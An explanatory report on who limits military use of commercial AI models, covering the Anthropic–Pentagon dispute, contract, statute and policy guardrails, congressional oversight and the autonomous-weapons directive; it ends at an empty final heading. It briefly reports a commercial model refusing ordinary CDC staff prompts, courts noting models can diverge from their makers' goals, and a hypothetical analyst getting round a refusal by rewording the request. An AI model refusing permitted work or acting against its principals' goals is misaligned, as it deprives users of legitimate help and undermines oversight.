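# Who sets the limits on military use of commercial AI models: elected governments, the law and the companies that build them

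## What does it mean for a military to use a commercial AI model?

A commercial AI model is a general-purpose system that a private company builds for many customers and supplies to a government under licence or contract. The same model may draft letters for a law firm and, on another network, summarise intelligence reports for an army staff. In May 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their products on its classified networks (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Anthropic was not among them, although its model Claude had been the first such model on those networks.

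Some companies that supply AI models to the military set rules on how customers may use them. Statutes and military policy also set limits, and the Pentagon holds that suppliers should not add to them. This disagreement became public in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions and the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defence work. To understand the dispute, readers need to know what the software does and who controls it once the military has it.

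### What the models do

The models at the centre of the dispute are large language models. Such a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data, then answers written requests, called prompts, with text such as a summary, a translation, a plan or computer code. When connected to other software, it can also act, for instance by searching a database and running a program on the results, but it makes mistakes. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that these models can diverge from their makers' goals or reproduce mistaken judgements from their training data, and that the risk rises when they act with little supervision.

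Much of the military's use of commercial AI is paperwork. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, offers staff several models for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and officials do not intend those models for combat, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The Pentagon told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, when a much larger staff normally takes six to nine months. The department's comparison does not measure the quality of the order. An official counted more than 2 million users in one week, well over half of the department's roughly 3 million people, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

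Other uses are closer to combat. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

### Recommending a target and striking it

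Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how it is used. Computer-vision models, a kind of AI that analyses images, find possible targets in the video and draw a yellow box round each. A person checks the label. The software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel, picks one and gives the order from the same screen. With a language model added, an analyst can ask in plain English what the enemy seems to intend, or have the model look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what to do next.

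CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. In an earlier series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS gives no figures for how often Maven's recommendations were wrong.

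Maven is a decision-support system. It finds, ranks and recommends, and a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A language model on its own is neither, but an engineer could build it into either. Suppose a model ranks targets for an officer. If somebody rewired the system to send the ranking straight to a drone's controls, the system would become an autonomous weapon, even though the model had not changed. Amodei objects to using today's models to run fully autonomous weapons because, he argues, they are not reliable enough. He supports the partly autonomous weapons now in use in Ukraine and thinks that fully autonomous ones may prove necessary.

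In practice, people can also blur the line. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds is still formally the one who decides. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser who welcomes the spread of these models in the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine.

### How a model reaches an analyst

The developer trains the model, and so shapes what it tends to answer or refuse. Anthropic makes a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. A developer's control after delivery became a central point in the litigation, because Pentagon officials argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to support this. A delivered Claude model does not change, and Anthropic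 cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government later narrowed its concern to the replacement, which could in theory arrive with hidden faults. The court answered that many suppliers of defence software could do the same if they wanted to. Much of this technical account comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government offered no evidence against it.

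The next company involved is the cloud host, whose data centres run the model. *Palantir Teams with Anthropic to Arm U.S. Defense with Cutting Edge AI* (ClearanceJobs, 2024) describes how Amazon Web Services took that role in November 2024, when it joined Anthropic and Palantir in offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. Government work runs on separate infrastructure. For example, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle has ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, with some capacity cleared for Top Secret material. The host controls the machines and takes part in security testing, but it does not decide how the model answers.

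The integrator builds the application that people use. In Maven this is Palantir, whose Artificial Intelligence Platform connects the language model to military data and to the buttons on the screen. The integrator therefore strongly influences what information reaches the model and what happens to its answers. It can also be a legal intermediary between the other parties. The companies whose platforms carried Claude to the Pentagon were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model.

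The network belongs to the Pentagon, which sorts its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 for classified data and Level 7 for top secret material. GenAI.mil runs at Level 5, though the Pentagon's chief AI officer wants to take it higher (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). The department decides which models to add to its networks and which to remove. In March 2026 a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would use Maven without Claude because the department had issued guidance against it (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But replacing a model is slow. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that classified systems take a lot of work to integrate and that he could not simply turn on a few other models.

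The analyst at the end of the chain sees the prompt and the answer, and can change only the prompt's wording. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

Other deals divide control differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would supply its models only through the cloud, run and update its own classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses), and send engineers with security clearances to work alongside the government. If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes it, the company can monitor and control its model far more than Anthropic can with Claude Gov. The announcement does not specify which prompts OpenAI's staff may read.

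### Four places where a limit can sit

A guardrail is any limit on how a military may use a model, whether it comes from a statute, executive policy, a contract or the model itself.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can see it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, by the same route | Everyone | Courts; Congress, through hearings and budgets |
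| Executive policy | The president, the defence secretary or their officials | The same officials, without a vote in Congress | Everyone, unless the government withholds it | Commanders and officials inside the department |
| Contract | The Pentagon and the supplier | Both, by agreement | The parties; others only if someone releases it | Either party, by ending the contract or going to court |
| The model | The developer | The developer, through a new version or through filters that it still runs | The developer in part; everyone else has to infer it from tests | The software, at the moment of the request |

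Laws passed by Congress are binding, subject to the Constitution, but they leave gaps. In a July letter to the defence secretary, US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.

Executive policy fills part of that gap. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A defence secretary can rewrite such a directive, and can also use policy to set contract terms. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" be written into every Pentagon contract for AI services, a term that prevents suppliers from forbidding any use the law allows.

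The contract is the hardest layer for outsiders to inspect. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the eight May agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. A contract can also be hard for the supplier to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit", since the company cannot see or block a breach.

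A limit built into the model works without anyone monitoring how the model is used. It takes effect immediately, but sometimes blocks people it was not meant to stop. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. Still, a military would understandably not want to discover such a refusal during an operation.

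### One request, four layers

Suppose an analyst gives a model the names of people in a city, with their phone locations and known contacts, and asks it to rank them by likely hostility to US forces. This is decision support, because the model doesn't fire any weapons and any action people take based on the list comes later.

If the city were abroad, in a war zone, statute would probably not stop the request, because American surveillance law mainly protects people inside the United States and Americans elsewhere. The law of war would govern a later decision to attack someone on the list. The directive on autonomous weapons would not stop the request either, because it involves no weapon system. Lower-level executive policy might. Military Times reported that Navy guidance prohibits personally identifiable information on GenAI.mil, so a Navy analyst who pasted the names in there would break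 the rules. But that guidance does not cover the classified system, where analysts would more naturally do such work.

Whether the contract allows the request depends on the supplier. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the request would be allowed. Under the terms that OpenAI published in March 2026, it would depend on the analyst's employer. Those terms exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, until they sign a separate agreement, but they do not exclude a military staff. The model might refuse, and if it did, it would be the only layer to act before the list existed. But it has little information beyond the prompt. It cannot check where the data came from or what the list is for, and after a refusal the analyst could ask instead for each person's number of contacts with known fighters, then sort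 the column by hand.

If the city were in the United States and the phone locations came from a data broker, statute might still not stop the request. Amodei objects that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. Executive policy is stricter. The contract language that OpenAI published refers to Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information, although the officials who apply those directives work for the department that wants the list.

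The answer changes most with the contract. Anthropic's policy bans mass surveillance of Americans, which would seem to clearly include ranking a whole city's residents. OpenAI's terms bar deliberate tracking of Americans and expressly cover purchased data. OpenAI's classifiers might catch the request, while Anthropic would have no way of knowing about it. A contract that allows "any lawful use", with no other restrictions, adds no limits beyond those already in the law. As before, the model might or might not refuse.

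A supplier's contract can prohibit something that Congress has not, which raises the question of whose limit holds when the contract and the law differ. Hegseth says no supplier may hold a veto over the armed forces, which answer to an elected president. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but he will not supply Claude for two uses.

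## How are elected officials meant to control military AI?

Hegseth's objection to a supplier's veto assumes that elected officials already control the armed forces. The US Constitution splits that control between Congress, which raises, funds and makes rules for the forces, and the president, who commands them. A civilian secretary, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, runs the Pentagon. Congress cannot fund an army for more than two years at a time, so each newly elected House of Representatives has to decide whether to keep paying for it.

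The Constitution does not say where Congress's power to make rules for the military ends and the president's power to command it begins. Congress can surely ban a type of weapon or refuse to fund it. A law setting how long an officer must study each target recommended by a decision-support system would be more contentious, because a president could call it interference in the conduct of a battle. Courts still start from a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing private steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised what he does and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. Most military uses of AI fall between these two cases, because Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden them in any detail, and this leaves a president a lot of freedom to act.

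The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a June memorandum, describes military AI as accountable through a chain of command that runs from the American people, through the president they elect, to the soldier. The argument for this is good, because voters can remove a president whose forces misuse AI, and a president can dismiss a secretary or a general, but no voter can remove the chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI. However, voters can only punish misuse they hear about, and the people in the chain have little reason to publicise it. In the American system, uncovering misuse is mostly Congress's job.

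### What Congress can find out and what it can stop

Congress's broadest tool is authorisation. Every year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and can create an AI programme, attach conditions to it or forbid it. The president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Congress rarely restrains a president without his signature. Limits that the president opposes have the best chance of becoming law as part of the NDAA, because it also contains things he wants.

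Congress authorises military programmes and funds them through separate appropriations, without which the Pentagon cannot lawfully spend. When Congress misses its deadline for appropriations, it usually passes a stopgap, under which agencies generally cannot begin new programmes. Late in 2026 the White House had to ask for exceptions in the next stopgap for munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile defence, according to Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP's $350 Billion, Coons Says*. Republicans also hoped for an extra $350 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate panel for defence spending, said the plan had no path forward.

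AI software is harder to control through the budget than a battleship, which has its own budget line. A licence for a commercial model can come out of a general software account, and changing its use from summarising reports to ranking targets may cost nothing. To stop such a use, Congress would have to define it and forbid spending on it, which again needs the president's signature or a majority large enough to override a veto.

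Committees can question officials in public or closed hearings. Hearings are better for getting claims on the record than for testing them, since the Pentagon chooses most of its own examples, such as the Army operations order written with GenAI.mil. Witnesses may also become harder to get. On 16 November 2026 the White House counsel, Will Scharf, directed agencies to get approval from two White House offices before any employee agrees to testify, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

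The Senate has strong leverage over nominees once, when it votes on whether to confirm them. A senator can ask a nominee for defence secretary whether he will keep the rules on autonomous weapons, but the answer does not bind him once he is in office. The Senate confirmed Hegseth as defence secretary in January 2025 by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, whose office runs GenAI.mil, does not need Senate confirmation.

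Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, including contracts and a model's test results. A single senator generally cannot, so Warren's July letter about the eight classified agreements was only a request. Subpoenas are harder to enforce against officials. A chamber can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute, and a civil suit can take years. The House committee that subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in 2019 did not hear from him until 2021. Companies have less to gain from such a fight, which makes suppliers an attractive source of information for Congress.

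### What the Pentagon already has to report

Congress has used recent NDAAs to demand regular information about autonomous weapons. Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days after changing Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, but the notice gives Congress no power to block the change. The act for 2025 added a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The act for 2026 requires notice when an official waives the directive's review of a new weapon.

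If the Pentagon complies with these duties, Congress should learn which weapons have passed review, which ones skipped it and when the rules changed. It would learn much less about commercial models, because the duties apply to weapons and most of the models in the present dispute are used at an earlier stage. Maven, for example, only supports decisions, so a language model inside it would not appear in a list of autonomous weapons, however much officers rely on it.

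The 2026 act deals more directly with AI models. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team from across the department to develop a common way of assessing them, and a steering committee to consider more advanced systems that may arrive later. Because the law requires both, a defense secretary cannot lawfully abolish them with a memo. But both are made up of Pentagon officials, and a secretary who has no use for them could give them little to do.

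Congress has few good ways to respond when a report arrives late or contains nothing useful. It can withhold money, but that may damage a programme it supports. It can also inconvenience the people responsible. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that the Senate's draft of the next defence bill contains many new reporting requirements and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Limiting travel is a fairly petty penalty, and its inclusion suggests that ordinary requests often fail.

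### The checks inside the department and beside Congress

Unelected officials do much of the daily supervision. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether a strike is lawful and review new weapons before forces use them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said afterwards that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

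Hegseth has since pushed for faster reviews. A memo he signed on 28 September 2026 calls for lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, do not need extensive review. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the equipment. Drones can kill soldiers while a review is pending, and the memo does not change the rules on using the equipment. But it makes rejecting a request more work than approving one, and Hegseth made that change without asking Congress.

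Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside their agencies, and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general could examine whether a unit used a model for forbidden surveillance. The defence secretary may halt an investigation that touches operational plans or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice of such dismissals and the reasons for them. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken this law, but declined to reinstate the inspectors.

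The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses whether military systems work. Congress created the office in 1983 to evaluate how weapons perform under realistic conditions and report the results to both Congress and the secretary of defense. This may be the most useful check elected officials have on military AI, because models that do well in a demonstration can fail when the data are poor or an enemy is trying to fool them, and legislators have no other way of knowing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, arguing that it duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

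The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's bill would make the office responsible for checking autonomous weapons against "adaptive adversaries". Congress had not settled the year's spending by late November and could still refuse the cut.

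The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and audits programmes, often at a committee's request. It can compare what the Pentagon promised with what it bought, which gives legislators expertise that does not depend on the department. However, GAO's recommendations are not binding, and an audit can take a year or more, by which time a supplier may have replaced the model twice. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but the law Congress passed kept it level.

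### When a president binds the executive

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, usually called NSM-25. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, gives the memorandum's full title, which refers to using AI for national security and to fostering its "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness." A companion framework barred national security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing people from the steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

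Biden imposed these limits, and his successor removed them, without needing a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which naturally reads as including the companion framework. The list had lasted about nineteen months. Other laws or policies may still impose some of the same limits on an agency.

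The new memorandum bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what is already illegal, so its practical effect depends on what the law allows. The published text has no equivalent of the old limits on nuclear decisions, casualty estimates and biometric inference. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain more limits or permissions. A standard clause at the end prevents anyone from suing to enforce the memorandum.

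Civil liberties groups and defence experts read the change differently. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change, because both memorandums make human commanders responsible for what AI does. The two views can be reconciled, because the general principle Horowitz describes survived but the specific prohibitions did not. He also doubts whether people will trust this White House to apply the principle, given its view of its own powers.

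NSPM-11 keeps most supervision within the executive branch. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, a provision widely seen as a response to Anthropic. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must report it within 30 days to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology. The memorandum does not require anyone to notify Congress. It also directs defence and intelligence agencies to develop their own testing methods and a test range. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, contrasts this with the Biden administration's voluntary testing of leading models through a civilian standards body. In-house testers can see classified uses that civilian testers could not, but they work for the agencies that want to use the models.

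### The order on contractors

If the Pentagon will not explain how it uses a model, a congressional committee can ask the company that supplies it. Congress was already questioning suppliers in other fields. In November 2026, executives of Oracle, which also sells classified cloud services, testified about their work on veterans' health records. On 20 November, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, President Trump signed an executive order that makes the White House an intermediary in such exchanges.

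The White House issued Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). According to Mayer Brown, the order requires a federal contractor to immediately notify the White House and the contracting agency of any request from Congress, including those already pending, about its communications or work with the executive branch. The contractor must then follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. The same duties apply to subcontractors. If a company fails to comply, agencies must consider penalties that include ending its contracts and barring it from future ones.

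The order does not distinguish between a subpoena, a letter and an informal question from staff. If Warren had sent her July questions to the eight AI companies instead of the Pentagon while this order was in force, each company would apparently have had to report the letter before answering it. The order sets no deadline for the White House to finish its review. A delay of several months could matter a great deal to a committee, because a Congress lasts only two years and a commercial model may be obsolete sooner.

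A president does have a serious interest to protect. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Protects the Executive's Privileges and Enhances Efficiencies* (2026) presents the order as a defence against "congressional overreach". According to the order, quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, agencies will share less with contractors if they cannot rely on confidentiality, and government programmes will suffer. If an AI company's engineers helped to plan a classified operation and the company gave their messages to a committee before the president could object, his privilege would be worth little. In August, before the order, the Justice Department had issued a supporting opinion that executive privilege can cover communications with some "private advisers".

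The problem is that the order goes far beyond that example. It requires notice of every request, even when no one has a plausible claim of privilege, and applies to companies that have never advised the president. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is clearly unconstitutional. The law firm Arnold & Porter is more cautious in *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). It notes that the Supreme Court has recognised a qualified privilege against Congress, and that the two branches disagree sharply about its scope. But an instruction from the White House does not cancel Congress's power to issue a subpoena or punish contempt. A contractor could therefore break a legal duty to Congress by obeying the president, or lose its government business by obeying Congress.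 For a company with large federal contracts, losing that business may be the more immediate threat, and it can happen before any court has ruled.

The mechanism was still incomplete at the end of November. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) points out that the order took effect at once but does not bind contractors automatically, so agencies have to inform them and require them to comply. The White House budget office must write guidance, also without a deadline. Much will therefore depend on the clauses agencies put into contracts.

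Employees can also alert Congress themselves. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that the order leaves in place a statute protecting staff of defence contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress. An engineer who reasonably believed that the Pentagon was using her company's model in breach of a law related to its contract could tell a member of Congress, and her employer could not lawfully dismiss her for it. The statute does not apply to the intelligence agencies, where some of the most sensitive uses are likely to be. Tillipman observes that it also does not protect the company itself from losing a contract for answering a committee.

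### Secrecy, flexible contracts and rules that a secretary can revoke

Even without the new order, classification makes it hard for Congress to use what it knows to put pressure on the Pentagon. Members can receive classified briefings, but many of their staff lack the clearances to help them prepare, and committee leaders often control who reads what. A senator who learns in a closed session that a model has been misidentifying targets can challenge the secretary there, but she cannot easily explain to voters why she wants to cut the programme. The May agreements cover classified networks, so this problem affects the uses that the companies and the Pentagon are arguing about.

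The form of the contract matters too. Congress lets the Pentagon buy some technology through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most of the normal procurement rules. OpenAI's first large Pentagon award, made in June 2025 and worth up to $200 million, was one of them. That April, according to Akin's *Trump Administration Seeks To Streamline Federal Procurement* (2025), President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to give such agreements a general preference in pending and future purchases, effective immediately. The agreements are faster and attract companies that would not put up with the usual paperwork. They also have support in Congress. Field describes lawmakers who worry that the Pentagon makes too little use of its existing flexible powers.

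Outsiders know less about what the parties agreed when the Pentagon uses a flexible "other transaction agreement". An ordinary contract contains many standard clauses that anyone can look up. In a flexible agreement the parties negotiate more of the terms, so an auditor or a committee needs the document itself to know who may inspect the system or what the supplier may refuse. It is also unclear whether the November order covers these agreements. The law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026) reads the order as covering work under federal procurement contracts. Other transaction agreements are not legally procurement contracts, and the order does not define "federal contractor". An AI company whose only Pentagon deal takes this form might be able to argue that the order does not apply to it, though it would be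 taking a risk with its main customer.

Many of the limits that Congress is trying to monitor are policies that officials can rewrite. This flexibility is sensible because AI changes quickly. NSPM-11 requires yearly reviews of the guidance for that reason, and a statute written around the systems of 2023 might already look outdated. But the flexibility also let Hegseth introduce "any lawful use" and let a president delete the 2024 prohibitions in one sentence. Nguyen concludes that the authority to set limits belongs with Congress, and wants it to write the main elements of the new policy into law, including the revised rules on autonomous weapons. Until Congress does so, those rules remain in Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, and the 2024 act gives him another 30 days to tell Congress what he changed.

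## What rules govern AI in decisions to use lethal force?

Directive 3000.09, the policy that the defence secretary had 90 days to update, is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed it in November 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. It sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon, and what they must check, before troops can use it. It does not ban such weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

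The law of war also applies, whatever tool a soldier uses. But both sets of rules focus on weapons and attacks, while militaries mostly use commercial models earlier, when staff are deciding what to attack.

### What the directive covers

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by whether the weapon or a person selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. It counts as autonomous even if a person can watch and stop it, as long as it would carry on if the person did nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and rank possible targets for the operator and time the shot.

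The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a specific group of targets instead of a single one. If she sees six tanks on a road and fires a missile that picks one of them, the missile is semi-autonomous because she chose the group. If she sends a drone to patrol a valley and hit any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous because she chose only a type of target and the drone finds the actual tank.

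Both kinds of weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a planner may have days to study a bridge as a target. The standard also does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and then let it select its targets.

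The more specific requirements are more restrictive. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request new instructions. Trained operators must be able to see what it is doing and turn its functions off.

The directive exempts mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. Horowitz said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive binds only the Pentagon, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has carried out its own drone strikes.

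### Who has to approve a weapon

If the Army wants a drone that finds and attacks enemy soldiers on its own, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, which usually begins once engineers have finished a preliminary design. The three are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people who are not targets and has passed a preliminary legal review.

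The Army must get approval again before it gives the drone to troops. This time the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the officials look for test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring the drone in use.

An approval does not cover a later version of a weapon if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially. This could matter a lot for commercial models, because a developer may replace a model several times during a drone's life. The directive does not specify how different the new model must be to require another approval. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs a new review, but only when a service or agency asks.

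Many weapons do not need the senior review at all:

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Autonomous weapon that an operator supervises, defending a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, and aiming only at equipment | No |
| Autonomous weapon that an operator supervises, defending deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, and aiming only at equipment | No |
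| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including every one that selects people as targets | Yes, before development and again before use |

The exemptions for defence are sensible, since nobody can approve each shot at forty incoming rockets. They still carry risk, because "equipment" includes aircraft with people in them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software.

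Automatic counter-drone guns would often fit the same exemptions. Legal review is one of the main remaining checks on those weapons, and in his September memo Hegseth calls for it to be finished within 10 days. He also tells officials to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, ExecutiveGov reports.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. Only the officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and design it for human judgement. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers.

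It is hard to know how often anyone has used this process. A Congressional Research Service report in 2019 found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Horowitz had confirmed, before the 2023 revision, that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Perhaps nobody had wanted a weapon that needed approval, or perhaps the prospect of the review led programme managers to keep an operator in charge of target selection. In the second case, the directive would have worked without anyone using its main procedure. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still sharing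 little about which weapons it had reviewed.

Better evidence exists on how closely staff follow the Pentagon's general principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. The 10 included weapons and tools that identify targets. Four officials told the auditors that their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but a reviewed weapon must meet the directive's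 requirement for continuous monitoring before it reaches troops.

### The overdue revision

President Trump's June memorandum also ordered annual reviews after the update, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September 2026, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

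A new text might change little. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original, called the 2023 version the first major update since 2012 in *Noteworthy*. Yet Breaking Defense found that the policy had grown from 15 pages to 24, mainly by adding ethical principles, a flowchart and the new working group, without any major new limits on development. But that revision came from an administration that was fairly comfortable with the old policy. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

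Hegseth's plans for drones make it more urgent to settle the wording. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with powers like those of a military service, to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. The target is for the command to begin operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Under the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The 2023 directive makes the heads of the services, special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons to senior review. It predates the new command, so the revision will need to settle who submits that command's weapons.

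### What the law of war adds

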